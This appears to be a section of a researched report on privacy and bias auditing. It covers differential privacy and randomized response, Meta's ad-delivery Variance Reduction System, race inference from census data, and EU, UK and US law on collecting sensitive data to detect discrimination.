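Newer results are more mixed. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of making models fairer on six real datasets and an artificial one. The methods did not consistently increase the risk of membership inference, and some, including one of the kind Chang and Shokri had used, reduced it for particular subgroups. The effect depended on the type of model, the method and the size of the subgroup.

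More information leaked about small subgroups in all the datasets. Suleymanov and colleagues explain this by calculating that, under simplifying assumptions, one person's influence on how a model treats their group is inversely proportional to the group's size. In a group of 25, each person supplies 4% of what the model learns about the group, compared with 0.2% in a group of 500. So the early claim that making a model fairer reduces privacy was too general, and having few people from a group is a greater concern. A company can avoid this kind of leak by using the demographic labels only to test the model, not to train it.

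### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what an organization publishes. The organization achieves it by adding random noise. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, any result the employer publishes can be at most e^ε times as likely with a person's data as without it. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection.

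The usual method for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, where the likelihood of a noise value x is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Suppose a reader knows that 40 of an employer's staff belong to group B and wonders whether one more person does. The employer sets epsilon at 0.1 and publishes a count of 43. The noise was +2 if that person belongs to the group and +3 if not, and +2 is 1.105 times as likely as +3. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the person belongs should now put it at 52.5%.

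| Epsilon | Largest ratio, e^ε | Standard deviation of the noise on a count | How far a 50% guess can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 14.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 73.1% |
| 4.5 | 90 | 0.3 | 98.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.2 | 99.97% |

The last column is a worst case, and real attackers often learn much less. But it shows how little "differentially private" means without the value of epsilon. Suleymanov and colleagues followed common practice in using an epsilon of 8 to train neural networks.

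The amount of noise also depends on what the employer adds it to. If a compliance team adds Laplace noise directly to the gap in selection rates, it has to add enough noise for datasets in which a group has only two members, where changing one person's label could move the gap by about 50 points. With an epsilon of 1, the noise in the hiring example would have a standard deviation of 71 points, which would make the answer useless.

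Hamman and colleagues propose Attribute-Conceal, a method that bases the noise on the actual sizes of the groups. In the same example, half the answers would be within 3.6 points of the true gap, but about one in sixteen would be off by more than 36 points. When they tested the method on 100 people's records, their attack failed to reconstruct group labels. But they used an epsilon of 100, at which the formal guarantee is practically meaningless, so the test doesn't show that other attacks would fail.

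An employer with one model to audit can do better by adding noise to four counts, the selected and rejected applicants in each group, and calculating the gap from the noisy counts. Changing one person's label changes two of the counts by 1 each, so each count needs twice the usual noise. With an epsilon of 1, the noise moves the gap by only about one point.

All these methods use central differential privacy, in which the employer holds the true labels and adds noise only to the results. The noise protects people from readers of the report, but not from a thief, an insider or a court order, because the true labels are still in the employer's file. Local differential privacy adds noise to each person's answer before anyone collects it, so there is no accurate file to take.

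### Small groups and repeated audits

The same amount of noise changes a small group's selection rate much more than a large group's. The table shows the typical change if the group's size is public and the employer adds noise only to the number selected.

| People in the group | Epsilon 0.1 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.16 points | 0.016 points |
| 200 | 7 points | 0.7 points |
| 15 | 94 points | 9 points |

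With an epsilon of 0.1, an auditor could measure the largest group's selection rate almost exactly but would learn nothing about the smallest group's. In the hiring example, the 8-point gap would have noise of about 6 points, so the employer could easily publish a gap of 2 or 14 points. With an epsilon of 1, the noise would be about 0.6 points and the gap would be clear.

Large audits can have both accuracy and strong protection. In simulated audits, Zaccour and colleagues found that minimizing or anonymizing individual records made results much less reliable, while adding noise to totals worked far better. An epsilon of 0.05 was enough for reliable estimates with more than 5,000 people, but audits of 1,000 people required about 0.5.

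Totals can also be enough to act on. When the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the algorithm that Dutch tax authorities used to look for childcare benefit fraud, it had only counts of correct and incorrect decisions by group, but these still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But Zaccour and colleagues compared only two racial groups in each simulation, and the smaller one made up at least a fifth of the people, so their results don't show how well an audit would work for a very small group, such as 15 Native American applicants.

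An employer could add less noise to a small group's counts, but members of small groups are the easiest to re-identify, so this would give the weakest protection to the people who need it most. It could merge several small groups, but that might hide discrimination against one of them. Waiting until it has data from several years of applicants is better, if the people harmed in the meantime can wait that long.

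Noise can also make a small count negative. If the model selected 2 people and the noise is −10, the employer has to publish −8 or change it. Replacing negative counts with zero makes small groups' selection rates too high on average, because it shrinks the largest downward errors and leaves the upward ones unchanged. Publishing the negative count avoids that bias, though the employer will have to explain it.

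Training a model with differential privacy has similar effects. Suleymanov and colleagues found that it reliably reduced membership inference, but the model's accuracy fell to nearly random guessing for some subgroups, often underrepresented ones. Protection can also be unequal, because epsilon sets the same upper limit on leakage for everyone but actual leakage can vary below it. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to measuring each record's worst case, and it showed larger differences in risk between groups than earlier tests had.

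Repeated audits weaken the guarantee because their epsilons add up. An employer that publishes a new noisy count every month with an epsilon of 0.1 reaches a total of 1.2 after a year. If the workforce hasn't changed, a reader can shrink the noise from 14 people to about 4 by averaging the twelve counts.

To keep the whole year's total at 0.1, the employer would have to divide it among the twelve reports, and the noise in each would have a standard deviation of 170 people. That is too much to be useful for a group of 200, so publishing once a year would be better. The employer can also repeat an old noisy figure as often as it likes, because that reveals nothing new. The same arithmetic applies when developers query a compliance team. Someone has to keep a running total of the privacy loss from every answer and refuse further queries once it reaches the limit, even from a team that has just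 fixed its model and wants to check the result.

### Adding noise to each answer

Randomized response is the simplest form of local differential privacy. Suppose a form offers six racial categories. Each person's device keeps the true answer with a probability of

e^ε / (e^ε + 5)

and otherwise sends one of the other five categories, chosen at random. Nobody who sees a recorded answer can be sure that it is the true one. With an epsilon of 4.5, the device keeps the true answer 94.7% of the time. With an epsilon of 1, it does so only 35.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% if it ignored the true answer and picked a category at random.

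The recorded totals are wrong, but an auditor can correct them because the probabilities are public. If N people answer and C of them appear in a group, the estimate of the group's true size is

(C − qN) / (p − q)

where p is the probability of keeping the true answer and q is the probability of switching to any particular other one.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to group B and epsilon is 1, so p is 0.352 and q is 0.130. About 35 members of group B keep their label, and about 117 other people switch to it, so 152 people appear in the group. Subtracting the 130 who would appear there if nobody belonged to it leaves about 22, and dividing that by the difference between p and q gives 100. To audit a hiring model, the auditor would correct the totals separately for selected and rejected applicants, then calculate the selection rates.

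| For 100 people in group B out of 1,000 | Epsilon 4.5 | Epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| People recorded in group B, on average | 104 | 152 |
| Share of those who really belong to it | 91% | 23% |
| Typical error in the corrected total | 4 people | 50 people |

With an epsilon of 1, a thief who stole the file and treated everyone labeled B as a member would be wrong about three-quarters of them. The noise would also make the audit less accurate. The estimate of 100 could easily be 50 or 150, while central noise with the same epsilon would change it by only one or two people. The relative error shrinks as more people answer. With 100,000 people, 10,000 of them in group B, it would be about 5%, so a large platform can use local noise that would make the employer's audit too inaccurate to be useful.

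LinkedIn uses randomized response with an epsilon of 4.5 on the survey answers in its encrypted bias tests. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is on the high end for a guarantee meant to stand alone, and they rely on encryption and deletion for most of the protection. LinkedIn adds the noise itself after members have given it their true answers, so the method, though "local" in the mathematical sense, does not hide the answers from LinkedIn or from a court that orders the company to produce them.

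The version with an epsilon of 4.5 has two further problems. If a group makes up only 1% of respondents, more than half of the people recorded in it don't belong to it, which makes the group hard to audit. LinkedIn also decided against storing the altered answers, so it presumably draws new noise for each test. Anyone who managed to link one person's records across several tests could then take the most common answer as the true one.

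### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's Variance Reduction System uses noisy measurements of race and gender to change who sees certain ads while the ads are running. The US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act in June 2022, alleging that Facebook's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to choose which users saw housing ads. In the settlement, Meta agreed to build the system and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads.

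*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Meta's system works. Meta compares the people who have seen an ad with those who could have seen it under the advertiser's targeting choices. It takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race with BISG. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of the ad's showings went to men and 60% to women, the "variance" is 10%, the share of showings that would have to move from women to men. To reach more of the group that has seen too little of the ad, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bid in the automated auction for each showing.

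Exact tallies would be vulnerable to differencing. Someone who could compare them before and after one more user saw the advertisement would learn how Meta had classified that user. Meta therefore adds noise to its measurements. The part of the system that changes the bids receives the noisy variance and a mathematical summary of the user, but not the user's race or gender. However, it has to learn from that summary which users are likely to belong to the group it needs to reach, so it may well end up with a stand-in for race. Imana and colleagues note that Meta does not disclose its epsilon, so nobody outside the company can tell how strong the privacy guarantee is.

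The settlement's targets specify what share of housing advertisements must have a variance below 10% or 5%.

| Variance | Advertisements shown at least 300 times | Advertisements shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Gender, up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a firm that Meta chose and pays with the Justice Department's consent, issued five compliance reports between June 2023 and October 2024. It recalculates the results from totals that Meta supplies. It has no access to the underlying data and runs no test advertisements, and the noise added for differential privacy makes the totals even harder to verify. Guidehouse can therefore catch errors in Meta's arithmetic but can't establish that the totals are right.

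Imana and colleagues independently tested the system by running the same advertisements with and without it. They turned it on by declaring advertisements for products such as golf and hair care to be housing advertisements. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. They had to estimate Meta's baseline by averaging the advertisements that ran with the system, which was bound to make those advertisements look close to the baseline. More convincingly, advertisements for very different products reached racially similar audiences once the system was on.

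With the system on, however, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In several comparisons, both groups saw less of the advertisement.

The system also seemed to have much less effect outside housing. Black users received 43–44% of a hair-care advertisement's showings when Imana and colleagues declared it to be about housing, and 55–60% when they declared it to be about employment or credit. Without the system, the share was 60–65%. They tested only one advertisement on three audiences, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for employment or credit advertisements.

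Meta could meet the targets and still show advertisements unevenly. The targets count showings rather than people, so an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. They also give every advertisement equal weight. Using data on political advertisements, Imana and colleagues calculated that Meta could exempt the largest 19% of advertisements, which account for 79% of all showings, and still meet a target of 81%. They don't claim that Meta does this.

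The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight and regular reviews would last until June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then or whether anyone outside the company still checks it.

### What noisy statistics still reveal about individuals

Differential privacy limits what a reader can learn from one person's participation, but not what the reader can learn about that person from everyone else's data. If published figures would let someone guess your race whether or not you were in the data, they can still do so when the differential privacy guarantee holds.

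The most important example is census tables. The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy partly because its own large study in 2018 had shown that attackers could reconstruct private information from published tables, according to Ferry and colleagues. But BISG, which estimates a person's race from their surname and address, needs only the tables from the census, and the noise added by differential privacy hardly affects it except in very small areas.

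An earlier example used an area with 2,000 White residents, 3,200 Black residents and 1,200 others, where BISG gave someone with a particular surname an 80% probability of being Black. If the Census Bureau added noise with an epsilon of 0.1, and the noise happened to raise the White count by 14 and lower the Black count by 14, the probability would fall from 80.0% to 79.8%. The estimate would be practically the same even if the person had refused to answer the census.

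Noise noticeably changes the estimate for a very small area. If a city block had 20 White residents, 32 Black residents and 12 others, the same errors would lower the probability to 58%. But anyone who wants a better estimate can use a larger area, or a language model that needs only the name. So differentially private census data don't make BISG estimates safe for a company to keep.

A breakdown by district in an audit report can reveal information about applicants in the same way. If noisy figures show that 60% of the applicants from one district belong to group B, a reader who knows that someone applied from there can infer a 60% chance that the person belongs to group B, even if the employer left that person's record out of the calculation.

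### Harm to a group as a whole

Differential privacy also doesn't stop people from using accurate statistics against a group. The block counts that helped the US Army find Japanese Americans in 1942 contained no names. In the earlier example, soldiers could find 80% of a minority of 1,000 people by searching 20 blocks of 100 residents each, which held 2% of the city's population. With an epsilon of 1, the noise on each count would be one or two people. A block with 40 members of the minority would still stand out from one with none, so the soldiers would find the same 20 blocks.

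With an epsilon of 0.1, the noise would mislead the soldiers somewhat. Suppose the rest of the city also consists of blocks of 100 people, and they search every block with a published count above 25. They would typically search about 18 of the right blocks and 40 wrong ones, visiting about 6% of the population to find around 70% of the minority. The privacy guarantee would hold for every resident, since no one's own census answer would have made much difference to the map.

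Published statistics can cause harm without identifying anyone. A hacker posted average test scores by race on New York University's website. The averages covered so many students that adding noise would hardly have changed them, and it would not have corrected the misleading comparison. The hacker also released individual applicants' files. Noise could have protected those applicants only if the university had published noisy totals and kept no files to steal.

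An employer worried about harm to a whole group has to decide which figures to publish before it decides how much noise to add. It could publish selection rates for the whole company and share the breakdown by district only with the people fixing the model. Outsiders would have more trouble checking why the rates differ, but the published figures would no longer show them where group B lives.

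## European law on using sensitive data to detect bias

In the European Union, a company needs legal permission to have group labels. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, bans the processing of special category data. These are data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used for identification, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" means nearly anything a company can do with data, from collecting them to deleting them.

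The GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data does not cover sex or age, so an employer can test a hiring model for bias against women or older applicants under the regulation's ordinary rules. But it needs an exception to the ban to test for bias against an ethnic minority, a religious group or disabled people.

### Why the usual exceptions fit badly

The GDPR has ten exceptions, of which explicit consent and substantial public interest come closest to fitting a bias audit.

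Consent has to be free, and the GDPR's preamble makes it doubtful that it is when one side has much more power, as an employer has over a job applicant. A bank could ask customers for their data after it has decided on their loans, when refusing to answer can't affect the decision. But it would then face the problem described earlier, where rejected people from group B don't answer and the audit finds a parity that doesn't exist. People can also withdraw their consent, and the bank would then usually have to delete their answers.

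Detecting discrimination is in the public interest, but a company can use the public-interest exception only if an EU or national law authorizes the processing and provides safeguards. The Dutch legal scholars Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023) that the GDPR therefore prohibited using sensitive data in bias audits in many circumstances.

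### Why estimating ethnicity does not avoid the ban

In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that the ban also covers data that indirectly reveals sensitive traits, which closed the most obvious way around it. A Lithuanian law required people in certain publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, which could include the name of a spouse or partner. A partner's name is not on the GDPR's list of special categories, but a reader can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from it. The court therefore ruled that publishing the name counted as processing special category data.

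Later rulings went further. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying them for someone else.

Proxy inference, which estimates ethnicity from data such as names and addresses, is a deduction of this kind. The ban applies even if the estimate is only 80% certain or is deleted a minute later, because calculating it is already processing. The status of the names themselves is unsettled. A language model can often guess ethnicity from a name, so the court's reasoning, taken literally, could turn every customer list into special category data. A company that keeps names only to send bills has a good argument that this goes too far, but an auditor who uses a model to estimate ethnicity from the same names does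 not.

### Who can rely on Article 4a

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act created an exception for bias testing, but only for providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or score people's creditworthiness.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. The new article also covers deployers, meaning organizations that use an AI system, and AI systems and models that are not high-risk. The change took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a web edition of the text.

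Moving the exception to an earlier chapter of the act also lets providers test their systems before the duty to look for bias begins. The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. If the exception had stayed in Article 10, it would have been postponed too.

Everyone who relies on Article 4a has to show that using the sensitive data is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, also have to be looking for possible biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Requiring only a possible bias is sensible, since a company can't know what a test will find, but it means that most systems that make important decisions about people will meet this second condition.

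### A lender tests its credit model

Suppose a lender has built its own credit model and wants to know whether the model disadvantages an ethnic minority, group B. The lender decides 40,000 applications a year, and about one in ten comes from group B.

Strict necessity limits how many people the lender can ask. If the model approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B, the lender could measure the gap to within about four points either way using answers from a representative 6,000 applicants, about 600 of them in group B. It would then struggle to justify asking all 40,000. It could justify asking more than 6,000 if it were looking for a gap of two or three points, because detecting a smaller gap takes more people.

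The lender then has to meet all six of Article 4a's conditions.

| Condition | What the lender could do |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough | Try the audit with neighborhood statistics first, and keep the result |
| Technical limits on re-use, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization | Replace names with codes, encrypt the answers, and store them in a system that can calculate only approval rates |
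| Strict, documented control of access | Let three named auditors use the system, bind them to confidentiality, and log every query |
| No transfer to other parties, and no access for them | Run the test on its own computers with its own staff |
| Deletion once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Set a period of nine months, long enough to test, repair and retest the model |
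| Written reasons why the sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data would not do | File its calculation of the sample size and the failed attempt with neighborhood statistics |

**Other data.** In the earlier lending example, approval totals for two mixed neighborhoods couldn't show which group did worse, which is good evidence that neighborhood statistics were not enough. When the neighborhoods were instead 95% and 5% group B, the lender could be sure from the totals that group B did worse. It would then have a weaker case for asking anyone's ethnicity, unless it needed to know the size of the gap.

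Synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) would not help much. If the lender's real records don't include ethnicity, artificial copies of them can't show how the model treats actual members of group B. Estimating ethnicity from surnames would not count as using other data either, because the estimates are also special category data.

**Other parties.** This condition is the most awkward because it has no exception for an outside auditor. On a strict reading, it rules out both a trusted third party that stores the answers and an arrangement like Airbnb's, where an outside partner labels the guests. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes contractors who process data on a company's behalf, but Article 4a uses the term "other parties" and does not define it. It is also unclear whether the condition would allow the lender to split each answer into random shares held by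 two organizations, neither of which could read an answer alone.

Forthcoming joint guidelines from the EU's data protection board and the European Commission might settle this. A lawyer for the board said at a 2026 conference covered by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the guidelines would deal with bias detection and include concrete examples.

The lender can't tell whether it has corrected the bias until it tests the repaired model, so it has a good reason to keep the demographic labels until then. After the test it has to delete them, even if it expects to change the model again next year and would need to ask a new group of applicants for the same information. The lender's written reasons for collecting the data remain on file, so a regulator can later check those, but can't check whether the lender calculated the gap correctly.

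If the lender had bought the model from a software company, the lender would be a deployer. It could still run the test, but the condition on other parties would stop it from sending its customers' labels to the software company, which is the only one able to repair the model. The lender could report the approval rates of 80% and 60%, but the software company would have to find the cause using other data.

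### What Article 4a leaves out

Article 4a does not require applicants to answer demographic questions. It also rules out any obligation to look for bias for deployers and for providers of systems that are not high-risk. Under this article, a lender that uses a bought-in model can choose not to test it for bias, even if its reason is to avoid creating evidence against itself. Only providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, once that duty under Article 10 begins to apply.

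The permission also covers only organizations that provide or deploy AI. A journalist or university researcher who wants to test the lender's model from outside cannot rely on it, and neither can a bank whose staff decide on loans without software. Its conditions add to the GDPR's, so the lender still has to tell applicants how it uses their answers and, if it collects them on a large scale, assess the risks beforehand.

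### Arguments over the wider exception

The Commission proposed Article 4a in November 2025 to make it easier for companies to test for bias without breaking data protection law. The preamble to the final regulation justifies the extension on the grounds that deployers can introduce bias themselves and that systems outside the high-risk list can also discriminate. Its example is a tool that scores applications for public permits or licenses and could in effect keep some groups from using a public service.

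Two data protection bodies supported the idea with reservations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), adopted in January, they accepted that processing sensitive data creates risks for the people it describes, but thought undetected bias could harm many more people once a system was in use. They also agreed that no list of high-risk systems could be complete.

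The Commission's draft required only that the processing be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" outside the high-risk provisions. The EDPB and EDPS wanted strict necessity throughout, and the final text requires it. They also asked for specific examples of systems that were not high-risk but justified the use of sensitive data, and the final text includes the one about permits and licenses. They wanted to limit the exception to biases serious enough to justify it. The final text does this only partly, because it lists kinds of harm but sets no threshold for how severe the harm must be.

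Digital rights groups objected to the omnibus as a whole. EDRi, a European network of such groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers should not have agreed to it, because it reopened key parts of the AI Act before they had started to apply and presented deregulation as technical simplification. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) reports that many civil society organizations rejected the official description of the changes as technical.

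These are not arguments against testing for bias. Disabled people have a particular interest in such tests, since information about a disability is usually health data and so falls under the ban. But one of EDRi's complaints bears directly on Article 4a. A provider that decides its system in a high-risk field is not high-risk must still register it in a public database, though the omnibus reduced the information it must give. So companies may now use sensitive data to test such systems, while outsiders can find out less about them.

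Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius weighed the arguments for and against such an exception before the AI Act passed. They worried about intrusion, theft, and companies using fairness as an excuse to collect more data than they need. Article 4a's conditions address the last worry better than an exception without conditions would have. A company that wanted an ethnic profile of its customers for marketing would have to break several of them. The article does not require companies to publish their written reasons or send them to anyone, so detecting a violation depends on how often regulators inspect those reasons.

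### Whether the limits would hold against the state

Article 4a sets out what companies may do with the labels but does not mention police or court orders. If the police demanded the lender's file, the lender could argue that the condition on other parties forbids it to hand the file over. The police would answer that the condition covers only what the lender does under Article 4a, and that they are acting under a different law. The article is too new for the courts to have settled this.

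The GDPR gives the police a fairly strong case. It lets national laws allow data to be used for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, in order to prevent crime or protect national security, if the measure is necessary and proportionate. Once the police have the data, a separate EU directive lets them process data on ethnicity or religion only where strictly necessary. That should make it much harder for them to obtain the ethnicity of all 6,000 people than the record of one suspect. Intelligence agencies are a greater worry, because national security is largely outside EU law.

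Police forces can also be deployers. The regulation expressly extends Article 4a to the law enforcement directive, so a police force may collect data on ethnicity to test its own AI tools for bias. The force would then hold the ethnicity labels itself, and only its internal technical limits and access controls would keep them from the officers who make arrests.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, helps enforce the AI Act. It supervises, among others, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. It can inspect premises, copy data and order a company to keep everything the office considers necessary to check compliance. Such an order could stop a company from deleting group labels on schedule, as Judge Saylor's order did with colleges' admissions records. But the office may use what it collects this way only for the purposes of the AI Act. That limit is clearer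 than the one Penn's employees had to rely on when the EEOC asked for their details.

The rule on sharing information with equality bodies is looser. These national agencies can obtain information and documentation kept under the AI Act if they need it for their work, through the authority that supervises the system. Europe could therefore see a dispute like the one at Penn, in which an agency with a genuine mandate to fight discrimination asks for records that identify the people it wants to protect.

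A later legislature could change all of this. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, widened the exception for bias testing about two years after passing it, and they could remove a safeguard just as easily. Still, Europeans have protections that Japanese Americans lacked in 1942, when Congress only had to amend a statute to open census records. A national parliament can't repeal an EU regulation. The EU's own lawmakers must follow its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires organizations to process personal data for specified purposes, and the Court of Justice can strike down a law that violates it. In 2014, the court struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's calls, but the directive dated from 2006. A list of names could be misused for that long before a court intervened, and a ruling would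 not stop a government that ignored the courts.

### The separate data omnibus

On the same day, the Commission proposed a second law, usually called the data omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. It is still a proposal, so the ban on processing special category data and its exceptions remain as described.

The proposal's new exception for developing and operating AI is easy to confuse with Article 4a. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the exception would apply only where a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in its datasets anyway, such as remarks about people's religion in text from the web. An auditor who asks people their religion aims to process that data, so they could not use the exception. Article 4a covers deliberate use, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*.

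Another proposed change could have affected audits more. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that the GDPR would no longer cover some pseudonymized data (records with codes in place of names). The GDPR might then not have applied to an outside body that held applicants' ethnicity under codes it could not match to names. That would have made independent audits easier, but with far less protection for a file that someone could turn back into a named list by obtaining the key to the codes.

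The Council rejected this change. Its position, agreed on October 21, 2026, keeps the existing definition and adds rules on pseudonymization, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. The two can negotiate a final text only after that. In its *Ranking* of who had proposed what, the privacy organization noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments from members of Parliament on the GDPR and online privacy alone.

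### The United Kingdom's equality-monitoring rule

The UK kept the GDPR's ban when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 makes an exception for equality monitoring. An organization may process data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation where this is necessary to check whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, with the aim of promoting that equality. The exception does not cover data on political opinions or trade union membership.

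The British rule is simpler than Article 4a and in some ways broader. It covers decisions by people as well as by AI, and it does not forbid access by other parties, so a British lender could hire an outside auditor under an ordinary data protection contract. The processing must be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". The organization must also have a written policy on how it complies with data protection law and how long it keeps the data.

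The UK data protection regulator's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* applies the exception to an employer that scores résumés with AI and asks a sample of applicants about their religion, to check whether the system treats people of some faiths worse. The regulator also counts a deliberate estimate of someone's ethnicity as special category data, even if the estimate is uncertain, so British auditors need the exception for proxy inference too. The regulator put the guidance under review after Parliament amended data protection law in June 2025.

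The British rule has two limits that Article 4a lacks. First, an organization can't rely on it to make decisions about a particular person, so a lender could not use the answers to reconsider one applicant's loan. Second, anyone in the data can tell the organization in writing to stop using their information. To comply, the organization has to be able to find that person's record, which gives it a reason to keep the list matching codes to names for as long as it keeps the answers. The rule would not stop the Home Office from seeking the same records on other legal grounds, as it sought data on London's rough sleepers.

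## United States law on collecting, inferring and withholding demographic data

The United States has no general ban on collecting sensitive data like the one in the GDPR. The rules depend on what a company is deciding, so a bank may have to ask about a customer's race when the customer applies for a mortgage but be forbidden to ask when the same customer applies for a car loan.

| Decision | May the company ask about race? | May it use an estimate? |
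|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | It must ask, though the applicant can refuse | If someone refuses in person, the lender must judge from appearance or surname |
| Car loan or credit card | No, except to test its own compliance | Yes, and regulators have done so too |
| Hiring with an automated tool in New York City | Yes, though the applicant can refuse | Not in the audit the city requires |
| Life insurance in Colorado | The state's AI rules don't require it | A 2023 draft rule would have required it |

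### Lending

Mortgage lenders record applicants' race under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act and report each application without a name. The government publishes most of the details, including race, census tract and approximate loan amount. This lets outsiders look for discrimination but also creates a risk of re-identification. If a lender made only one home-purchase loan of a given size in a tract in a given year, anyone who compares the data with public property records can learn the buyer's recorded race.

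For most other consumer loans, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to ask applicants their race. This prevents loan officers from using the answer against applicants, but it also leaves regulators without the data to check whether a car lender treats Black borrowers worse. Regulators therefore turned to BISG, as in the case that led to the $98 million fine.

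The regulation has an exception that fits a bias audit quite well. A lender may ask about race, religion, national origin or sex for a "self-test" of its compliance. The lender must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that federal law prohibits using their answer or refusal against them.

Congress took a different approach to small-business loans in 2010, requiring lenders to ask whether women or members of minorities own the business but letting applicants refuse to answer. Where feasible, the people deciding on the loan may not see the answers, and the record may not contain anyone's name or street address. This is close to the separation that privacy specialists recommend for bias audits, but implementing it has taken more than a decade. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule in 2023 for lenders making at least 100 such loans a year.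 In November 2025 it proposed raising the threshold to 1,000 and starting compliance in January 2028.

The CFPB also proposed that month to end liability under Regulation B for neutral lending practices that have unequal effects. This would remove one of lenders' main legal reasons to measure disparities. Deliberate discrimination would still be illegal, and the same measurements can help expose it.

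### New York City's audits and Colorado's insurance rules

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined. Under the city's guidance, the auditor may not infer a candidate's sex or race. If too few candidates have reported this information, the auditor can use test data.

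This avoids BISG's errors, but missing answers can still distort the audit. In the earlier survey example, the city's rules would have the employer publish a perfect ratio of 1.0 and note that it did not know the demographic group of 330 people, although the true ratio was 0.6. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a low one can keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for candidates. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one problem among 32 companies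 it reviewed, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination by insurers through their use of algorithms and outside data. The regulation that followed covered life insurers from November 2023 and car and health insurers from October 2025. It deals with governance, such as documenting how an insurer tests its models, and doesn't prescribe a way to infer race.

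A separate draft, from September 2023, would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race with BIFSG, the version of BISG that adds first names, and to investigate further if approval rates differed by five percentage points or more. A rule with a fixed threshold also needs to specify exactly how to calculate the gap. For the lender with a true gap of 20 points, weighting by probability gave 7.2 points. At the same ratio, a true gap of 12 points would have come out as about 4.3 and triggered no investigation.

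### Why federal agencies rarely had the data

The federal government has had trouble measuring disparities in its own programs, partly because of laws meant to protect the public. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires agencies to collect only the personal information they need for their statutory tasks, to use it only for the stated purpose, and to avoid sharing or linking it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, an agency usually has to invite public comment and get approval from the White House budget office before adding a question to a form.

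President Biden ordered agencies in 2021 to assess whether their programs served different groups equally. *The Privacy-Bias Trade-Off*, a Stanford policy brief by Gupta, Wu and colleagues (2023), reports that 21 of the 25 agencies that filed plans called the lack of demographic data a substantial barrier. Eight planned to change their forms, four to link records, two to run surveys and one to estimate the missing data. Thirteen described their plans only partly or in general terms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

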